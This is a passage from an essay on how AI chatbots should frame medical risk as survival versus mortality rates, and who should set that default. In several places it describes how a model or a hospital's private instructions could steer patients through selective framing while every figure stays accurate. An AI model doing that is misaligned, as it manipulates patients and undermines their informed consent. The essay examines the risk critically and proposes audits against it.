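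A chatbot could also choose the frame by the true reference point, which is the survival rate under the alternative treatment. In McKenzie and Nelson's experiment, speakers tended to describe surgery by its survival rate when fewer patients survived without it. A chatbot could follow the same rule, quoting survival when surgery has more survivors than the alternative and mortality when it has fewer. In the lung cancer problem, surgery has fewer survivors than radiation immediately after treatment and at one year, but more at five years. The rule would therefore call for the mortality frame at the first two dates and the survival frame at the third. To use one frame throughout, the developer would have to decide which date matters most, and patients disagree about that.

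Factual rules can settle the choice of frame in easier cases. If one drug saves more lives than another and has no drawbacks, a developer can test which wording helps the most people see that, and use it. The developer still has to care whether patients understand, but the value-free ideal allows this because it excludes only moral and political values from judging evidence, not values such as accuracy and clarity. Facts are not enough when each frame helps patients see something different, or when the better option depends on what patients want.

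### When the effect is small

The framing effect may also be too small to matter. In Macchi and Zulato's test of clearer wording, the gap between the frames was only about 2 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, a gap that size would lead about 20 more to choose surgery, resulting in two more deaths during treatment and two or three more people alive after five years.

But an AI system may answer the same question far more often than any doctor. Among 100,000 patients, a gap of 2 percentage points would change which treatment 2,000 of them choose. About 200 more would die during treatment, 180 fewer would be alive after a year, and 240 more would be alive after five years. Doctors' frames partly cancel out across a country because their habits differ, whereas a widely used system with one default would push everyone the same way.

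Douglas accepts that some risks are too unlikely to consider, such as being hit by a meteorite. In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas adds that deciding an uncertainty is unimportant "is always a moral judgment". Betz thinks this goes too far, because everyone rightly ignores some doubts, such as whether coal burns. Both points apply to frames. We can ignore the frame without a moral theory when a chatbot gives the odds of rain, but ignoring 200 deaths because they are few compared with 100,000 patients would need a defense.

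### Does every choice of frame express a value?

A system that states a risk has to choose some frame, and when that choice affects treatment decisions, saying which frame is better usually requires values. The argument supports this weak conclusion, but not the stronger one that every choice of frame expresses a value.

Two developers could each build a chatbot that says "90% survive" when patients ask about an operation. Anna chose that wording because she thinks patients give up on surgery too easily, and Ben chose it because he always names the larger number. The chatbots have the same effect on patients who ask about this operation, but only Anna's choice expresses a view about surgery.

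If only 30% of patients survived an operation that was still their best hope, Anna's chatbot would still quote the survival rate, while Ben's would say that 70% die. If a new study showed that the surgery was useless, only Anna would change her wording. A researcher could test a real system by varying the survival rate and the merits of the operation separately. If the frame changed with the merits, that would be some evidence that the system was making a recommendation.

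Many systems may have no Anna or Ben, because nobody chose the frame. Rudner warned scientists against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and thought they should be precise about them instead. His warning only partly applies to an unplanned frame. If nobody thought about the frame, there is no hidden judgment to uncover, but the frame still affects patients, and somebody could measure that effect and decide whether to accept it.

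### What patients may read into an AI system's frame

A frame can look like advice even when it expresses no value judgment. When a doctor says "90% survive", a patient may reasonably take it as a hint that the operation is better than the alternative. A chatbot may use the same words out of habit, even if they reflect no judgment about the operation.

Such habits can come from training that had nothing to do with risk. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that language models used more empathetic language and validated the user more after training on examples chosen to instill open-mindedness, justice or personalization. The training didn't affect how well they answered questions. The study did not look at survival and mortality rates, but a developer who trained a chatbot to be warm might also unintentionally make it quote survival rates more often, and accuracy tests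 might not reveal the change.

The earlier made-up example of information leakage shows how far this might mislead a patient. Before the doctor spoke, she had reason to think there was a 50% chance that the operation was better than the alternative. Hearing a survival rate from the doctor raised that to 60%, and hearing a mortality rate lowered it to 20%. Suppose she instead asks a chatbot that gives the survival rate for 95% of operations and the mortality rate for the rest, whether or not the operation is the better choice. Its frame carries no information, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If she interprets the chatbot's frame as she would the doctor's, she will be 10 points too hopeful after a survival rate and 30 points too gloomy after a mortality rate. The mortality rate misleads her more because that frame is unusual, so she assumes the speaker had a reason for using it.

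A chatbot's choice of frame might carry some information. Language models learn from text by people, including doctors, who may have chosen their frames for a reason. A model could have picked up part of the pattern in their choices, so it might quote survival slightly more often for operations that work. Nobody seems to have checked, so a patient can't know how much weight to give the wording.

The user's question can make choosing a frame harder. A frightened patient who asks about the chance of dying will probably get a death rate. She may take it as a sign that the chatbot is worried too, even though it only answered her question.

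Telling patients that the wording is not a recommendation probably wouldn't be enough, since Leong's students responded to the frame even when they knew that a computer had picked it at random. Telling patients how many people survive without the operation would help more.

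## Who should choose the frame an AI system uses?

Patients should have the final say on how their odds are presented. Most will never state a preference, so someone else has to set a default. The company that develops the AI system is best placed to set it, as long as the default gives both the survival and mortality figures and outsiders can check that the system follows it. A hospital that runs the system knows more about its own operations, but it may also gain from what patients decide. Professional bodies have less to gain, but they have mostly written their advice for leaflets and decision aids.

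### Consent that depends on the frame

Surgeons need a patient's consent before they operate. If a patient agrees after hearing "90% survive" but would have refused after hearing "10% die", it isn't obvious that she has consented.

Suppose a patient agrees to surgery but would have refused if she had heard a different, equally informative description of it. The philosopher Jason Hanna, in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (2011), argues that her agreement has no bearing on whether the surgeon may go ahead. It suggests that she has waived her right to refuse, but the fact that she would have refused under the other description suggests that she hasn't. Eric Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed* (2016), takes a milder view and compares framing to ignorance. A patient who doesn't know the main risk of an operation can't validly consent to it, but her doctor can solve that by telling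 her. Chwang argues that a doctor can likewise make consent valid by removing the framing effect.

The 1982 lung cancer experiment gives a rough idea of how many patients' choices could depend on the frame. In it, 82% chose surgery in the survival frame and 56% in the mortality frame. If the mortality frame never pushes anyone toward surgery, then 26 of every 82 people who accept surgery in the survival frame, almost a third, would have refused it in the mortality frame. On Hanna's view, a surgeon could not rely on these patients' consent, and the surgeon could not tell which patients they were.

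The same calculation gives only 3% with Macchi and Zulato's clearer wording. This supports Chwang's position, because most of the problem went away once people understood the figures. The participants were students imagining an illness, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to real clinics.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as properly informing a patient. As Yeo describes it, Simkulet thinks a frame misleads patients if it makes them more afraid or hopeful than the treatment warrants, while Cohen thinks a doctor who gives accurate data has disclosed enough. Someone applying Simkulet's standard would have to decide how afraid a person should be of a 10% chance of death, which is hard. Cohen's standard is easy to apply but would let doctors pick whichever number gets the answer they want. Yeo avoids the question of emotion and argues that doctors owe patients precise survival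 and mortality rates, so a frame that suggests the wrong range of outcomes breaks that duty even if every word is true.

In practice, a doctor can meet most of these demands by giving the chances of both survival and death, making sure the patient understands them, and asking whether she still wants the operation. If she does, she has confirmed her choice knowing both numbers. Their order might still have influenced her, but that is much less worrying than leaving one out.

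A chatbot doesn't obtain consent for surgery, so it can't take over this duty. But it can make the surgeon's job harder, because a patient who read survival rates on her phone the evening before may have made up her mind before the surgeon gives her a balanced account. Surgeons could ask patients what they have already read.

### Should anyone steer patients toward the better choice?

So far the aim has been to stop the frame from influencing patients, but some doctors and researchers would rather put that influence to good use. Wheeler, Szymanski and colleagues (2011), in *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making*, propose using it to discourage routine use of the PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. The test finds many cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating them can leave men incontinent or impotent. In one trial, screening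 cut deaths from prostate cancer by 20%, and in another it made no difference.

Patients weren't hearing a balanced account of the test. In a survey of men who had discussed it or had it, health care providers had emphasized its benefits in 71% of cases and its harms in 32%. Wheeler and colleagues propose that men should go without the test unless they ask for it, take perhaps a week to think it over, and read material that stresses the harms for as long as the benefits remain unproven. For example, of every ten men with an abnormal result, three have cancer and seven don't, and focusing on the seven false alarms makes the test look worse.

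This proposal's main strength is that it starts from how patients actually decide. Fear of cancer and enthusiastic doctors already push men toward the test, and a balanced leaflet may not be enough to correct for that. The proposal also leaves every man free to have the test.

Steering men toward a choice requires knowing which choice is better, and the evidence on prostate cancer screening was unsettled. Wheeler and colleagues mention a third trial in which screening halved the risk of dying from the disease. If later trials had agreed with it, the leaflets would have steered men toward the worse choice. Men also want different things. A man whose brother died of prostate cancer may gladly accept a risk of incontinence for a small chance of avoiding the same death.

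The same frame can also have opposite effects on different readers. "Seven out of ten don't have cancer" may discourage a man who is deciding whether to have the test, but it will comfort a man who has just had an abnormal result. A chatbot that used the sentence to discourage testing would need to know which man was asking.

Yeo allows steering by frame only when it would prevent great harm or greatly increase a patient's autonomy, when it works reasonably well, and when no honest method would work as well. Few cases would meet all three conditions. Even in the 1982 experiment, most people would probably have chosen the same treatment in either frame. A doctor who thinks surgery is better can usually say so and explain why, which gives the patient a reason she can question. An AI system can also advise openly, by saying "The evidence favors surgery if living past five years matters most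 to you" instead of quoting only the survival rate to get the same result.

### The developer's default

The main argument for leaving the choice to the developer is that it can change the frame in every answer its system gives and test the change before releasing it. A written default also makes the system predictable. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) gives this as a reason for having defaults. A model could in theory work out how to answer each question from general principles, but people would find it harder to know what to expect.

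If an AI company chose the frame, a handful of people would be deciding how millions of patients hear their odds, which is a problem. OpenAI itself argues against AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

An AI system's frame might not be chosen deliberately. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, point out that OpenAI trained its early model InstructGPT with a team of only about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's own. If people in that job find "90% survive" more pleasant than "10% die" and rank it higher, the model could learn a survival frame that no one at the company discussed. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but a written default would at least give the company a standard to check its models against.

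OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It reorganized the rules around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of these values are relevant to framing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

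In the new version, OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the likely regret after sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model would break this rule if it quoted death rates to steer a patient away from surgery because it predicted that the patient would one day be glad to have refused.

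An earlier version of the Model Spec also barred models from steering users by selective emphasis, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. That rule would apply to Anna, the imaginary developer who quotes survival rates because she thinks patients give up on surgery too easily. It would be harder to apply to Ben, who always names the larger number and isn't trying to steer anyone.

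In the January 2026 version of its constitution, the rules for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis, misleading implications or technically true statements. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. But Claude may choose what to emphasize out of compassion, as long as it doesn't mislead. Either rule could apply to emphasizing a survival rate to a frightened patient, because doing so is kind but may also make her think the operation is safer than it is.

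None of these principles specifies whether a model should write "90% survive", "10% die" or both. The ban on false impressions comes closest, but whether a sentence violates it depends on what the patient infers. A patient who subtracts correctly gets the same fact from either number, but one who takes the survival rate as a recommendation has a false impression if the system quotes survival rates to everybody. A developer could settle the matter by adding a rule that the model should give both outcomes when a risk has two complementary ones, unless the user asks for only one.

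The level of authority the developer gives that sentence would matter too. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI assigns each rule such a level. A model may drop a "guideline" when the context merely suggests that the user wants something else, but only an explicit instruction overrides a "user-level" default. If the two-number rule were a guideline, a frightened question such as "Am I going to die?" might lead the model to give only death rates. If it were a user-level default, the model would give both numbers until the user explicitly asked for just one.

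OpenAI's latest changes make this less certain. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. The user's preference would decide the frame if OpenAI treats it as style, but the case for keeping both the survival and mortality figures is stronger if OpenAI treats it as part of honesty.

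### The hospital or firm that runs the system

A hospital often knows things the AI company doesn't. It has its own death rates for each operation, it knows which patients it turns away, and its doctors can see when a leaflet confuses people. It can also be held responsible if a patient is harmed. So there is a good argument for letting it decide what its own chatbot tells patients.

A hospital may earn more when patients choose surgery, and an insurer may save money when they don't. Yu and colleagues show how easily either could influence the same model. They gave GPT-4 the case of a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose family wanted growth hormone, and told it to answer as his doctor, his insurer or his parents. The doctor might worry about two years of daily injections for little or no gain, while the boy might think even two extra centimeters would be worth it. Yu and colleagues think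 it is useful to be able to adjust a model, but this raises the question of whose values its advice to the patient reflects.

Framing would be an easy way to exploit this. A hospital could instruct its chatbot to give only survival rates for surgery, and an insurer could instruct its own to give only death rates. Both chatbots would pass an accuracy test because every number would be correct.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives developers, the businesses that build on its models, "broad latitude", on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers to competitors. Mowshowitz reports that the order of authority is basically the same in the new version. Competition is weak protection for a patient, who can't easily change hospitals over a chatbot's wording of a risk and won't know that it left a number out. The 2025 Spec notes that users may have different goals from the developer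 and may not know what instructions it gave the model.

One rule, which Maginative reports from an earlier version, offers more direct protection. It lets a business adjust the AI's style but forbids having the AI pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A hospital could comply by telling patients, "This assistant gives survival rates because our surgeons asked it to." Few hospitals would want to display that sentence, which suggests that patients would object to the practice.

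It would be sensible to let the hospital supply the figures, the dates and the comparison with other treatments, but not to let it omit either the chance of survival or the chance of death. The hospital could still ask for an exception where showing both numbers makes a page too confusing, and test the shorter version on patients.

### Professional bodies and regulators

If patients prefer chatbots that sound hopeful, a company that always gives death rates may lose users to one that doesn't. Competition would then push every company toward the survival frame, whether or not it helps people decide. A rule that applied to every company would remove that pressure. Professional bodies and regulators, which sell neither the operation nor the chatbot, can set one.

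The UK's Patient Information Forum publishes advice to include both frames, for example by saying that a treatment succeeds for 97 out of 100 patients and fails for 3. Researchers and clinicians wrote the International Patient Decision Aid Standards for tools that help patients choose a treatment. Under their original checklist, a good tool should use both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death rates, and should let patients choose how to view the probabilities.

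The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2023 on presenting numbers in consumer drug advertisements. It recommends giving absolute figures, as percentages or as frequencies out of 100, and including them whenever a company quotes a relative change. Absolute figures would have helped the people in the drug survey who read only that a new drug cut deaths by a third. The guidance covers only drug companies' promotions, and the companies don't have to follow it.

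None of this advice binds the company behind a chatbot, and it is not entirely consistent. PIF recommends giving both frames, but it also lists the finding that leaving out "redundant mortality outcome statistics" can work better when the information is in pictures. That finding comes from the breast cancer experiment, in which people who saw only survivors were better at reporting their total chance of survival. A regulator who required both numbers in every chart might therefore make some charts harder to read.

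A workable rule would be narrower. It could require the main risk of death to be stated in writing as both a chance of survival and a chance of death, leave decisions about charts to whoever tests them, and require companies to publish any other frame they use. Regulators are slow to revise rules, so it makes sense for them to mandate only what new evidence is unlikely to overturn.

### Letting the model decide each time

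The best argument for letting the model choose the frame is that it could adapt to each person, as a good doctor does. It could give the death rate first to someone who asks about dying, switch to a frequency for someone who struggles with percentages, and give only one of the two rates when a page is already full of numbers.

If the model chose the frame for each patient, it would have to infer what the patient needs from a few lines of text, and it could get this wrong. Models also don't always give the same answer to the same question, so two patients who ask it might read different frames for no reason. If the model tried to work out which choice would be best for the patient, it would be doing what OpenAI's new rules warn against.

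Those rules may not help it much with hard cases either. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the right course is unclear. Most people can agree that a model should mention the drawbacks of sending an angry email, but it is harder to say what it should do for a dying man who wants encouragement and also has to decide about surgery by Friday.

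It is reasonable to let the model choose the order, tone and amount of detail, because a mistake there still leaves the patient with both the survival and mortality rates. Letting it choose which rate to leave out is riskier, and nobody has shown that models do this well.

### Asking the patient

Patients know best how they like to hear bad news, and letting them choose respects their right to decide how much they learn. These are good reasons to give them the final say, but their preferences are less clear than one popular statistic suggests.

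In one interview study, 25 of 26 people preferred positive framing. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could have been as low as 80%. In the larger study in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, only 43% preferred positive framing. Neither study tested the difference statistically. A developer who used the survival frame for everyone because "patients prefer it" would ignore the third of people in the larger study who preferred negative statements.

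People also can't always tell which wording will inform them best. The same review describes a 2018 experiment by Kang in which some people read a description of a small kidney tumor in words alone, and others also got numbers and a picture. Those who read only words felt they understood the description better. But those who also got the numbers and picture were less likely to want to see a surgeon about a 2-centimeter tumor, so the extra information mattered to their choice.

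So a system that asks should explain what the patient would miss. It should also avoid influencing the answer. "Would you like to hear your chance of survival?" invites a yes, and "Do you want the good news or the hard truth?" makes one choice sound cowardly. A more neutral version would be:

"I can tell you how many people live, how many people die, or both. I can also describe the risk without numbers, or leave it out. Which would you prefer?"

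The options without numbers are there because some patients want them. In a 2018 study in the review, 28% of patients wanted survival information in words only, 43% wanted words and numbers, 8% wanted numbers only and 3% wanted no information. But words such as "fairly safe" express a judgment, so the system should tell the patient that numbers are available if she changes her mind.

The system should ask patients whether they want the chance of living or the chance of dying before it gives any figure, since a patient who has already read "90% survive" is no longer choosing freely between the two. It should randomize which option the question names first for each patient, so that developers could check whether the order affects the answer. In a hypothetical case where 60% of patients picked survival when it came first and 45% when it came second, the order would be influencing the answer.

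If the system asks patients which frame they want, it should not preselect an answer. Wheeler and colleagues cite evidence that people were almost twice as willing to be organ donors when they had to opt out as when they had to opt in. If "survival only" were preselected, many patients would get it without wanting it. Patients who skip the question should get both the survival and mortality numbers.

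A chatbot with memory may apply a user's earlier choice of frame to a new decision. OpenAI's new Spec has a section on how models should use past conversations, and Mowshowitz describes part of the advice as working such information in silently or naturally where possible. That is fine for a fact such as where someone lives, but a woman who asked for only survival rates during her own cancer treatment may want something different two years later, when she is helping her mother decide about a hip operation. If the system applies her earlier preference, it should tell her that it is leaving out the death rate and offer to add it.

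A patient may have a firmer view about what she hopes to live for than about which frame to use. Yu and colleagues describe methods that doctors have long used to measure what patients hope for. In one, patients say how much time in good health they would trade for a given time in worse health. Another, the standard gamble, resembles the gambles in the 1978 interviews with lung cancer patients. It gives the chances of both the good and the bad outcome, so it is a kind of mixed frame.

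These methods take time, and Yu and colleagues warn that wording can influence the answers. A chatbot could use a simpler version and ask the patient whether she hopes to reach a certain date or event. If she wants to see her daughter graduate in two years, the chatbot can give the two-year figures for each treatment. That would probably help her more than any choice between "survive" and "die".

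### One default for many patients

A widely used chatbot reaches far more patients than any one doctor, so even a small effect from its default frame could change thousands of decisions. Anthropic similarly warns in its constitution that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

But a chatbot is much easier to check than a doctor. A researcher can send it the same question hundreds of times and count how many answers give both numbers. If 380 of 400 do, or 95%, the chatbot's true rate on that question is probably within about two percentage points of that. The equivalent check on doctors would mean recording thousands of conversations. The PSA test survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite had to rely on what men remembered.

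This check is still needed after a company publishes a rule. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A company could announce that its chatbot gives both numbers and be wrong about how often it does.

Auditors would also have to test the system that patients use. A test of the developer's model on its own would miss a hospital's private instruction to quote only survival rates, as well as what the chatbot remembers about a particular patient. Hospitals could give auditors access to their own versions, and developers could repeat the test whenever they release a new model. If the auditors found a problem, the developer could correct it for everyone at once, whereas retraining every doctor in a country would take much longer.

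### The same operation under three policies

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot, "How risky is this operation?" In this invented example, 95 of every 100 people who have the operation are alive after a month, and 75 are alive after five years. Of every 100 similar people who don't have it, 99 are alive after a month and 60 after five years.

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| The developer's default gives both numbers | "Out of 100 people who have this operation, 95 are alive a month later and 5 have died. Without it, 99 are alive and 1 has died. After five years, 75 are alive and 25 have died with the operation, compared with 60 alive and 40 dead without it." |
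| The hospital allows only survival rates | "Out of 100 people who have this operation, 95 are alive a month later, compared with 99 without it. After five years, 75 are alive, compared with 60 without it." |
| The patient chooses, and has asked for deaths | "Out of 100 people who have this operation, 5 die within a month, compared with 1 without it. Within five years, 25 die, compared with 40 without it. I can give you the survival figures too." |

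All three answers are accurate, and all three include what happens without the operation.

The answers may still leave different impressions. Under the square-root rule used earlier to illustrate prospect theory, the difference between 95 and 99 survivors at one month has a value of 0.20, and the difference between 75 and 60 at five years has a value of 0.91. The later benefit therefore feels more than four times as large as the early danger in the hospital's answer. For deaths, the values are 1.24 and 1.32, so the two seem nearly equal to the patient who asked for deaths. The rule gives no value for the developer's longer answer, but in most trials people who read both survival and death rates chose much like those who read only survival rates.

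The hospital would probably prefer its own answer, which is short and hopeful and makes surgery look good. The developer's answer uses eight figures to cover what the others cover in four, and some patients will find that tiring. The third answer suits the patient who asked for it, but the chatbot had to ask her a question before it could answer.

The policies differ most if the patient asks directly, "Could I die?" Under the developer's default, the chatbot can tell her first that 5 people out of 100 die within a month, and then that 95 survive. If she has chosen to hear about deaths, it also tells her that 5 die. Under the hospital's rule, it would have to tell her that 95 out of 100 are alive a month later, and she would have to work out the number of deaths herself.
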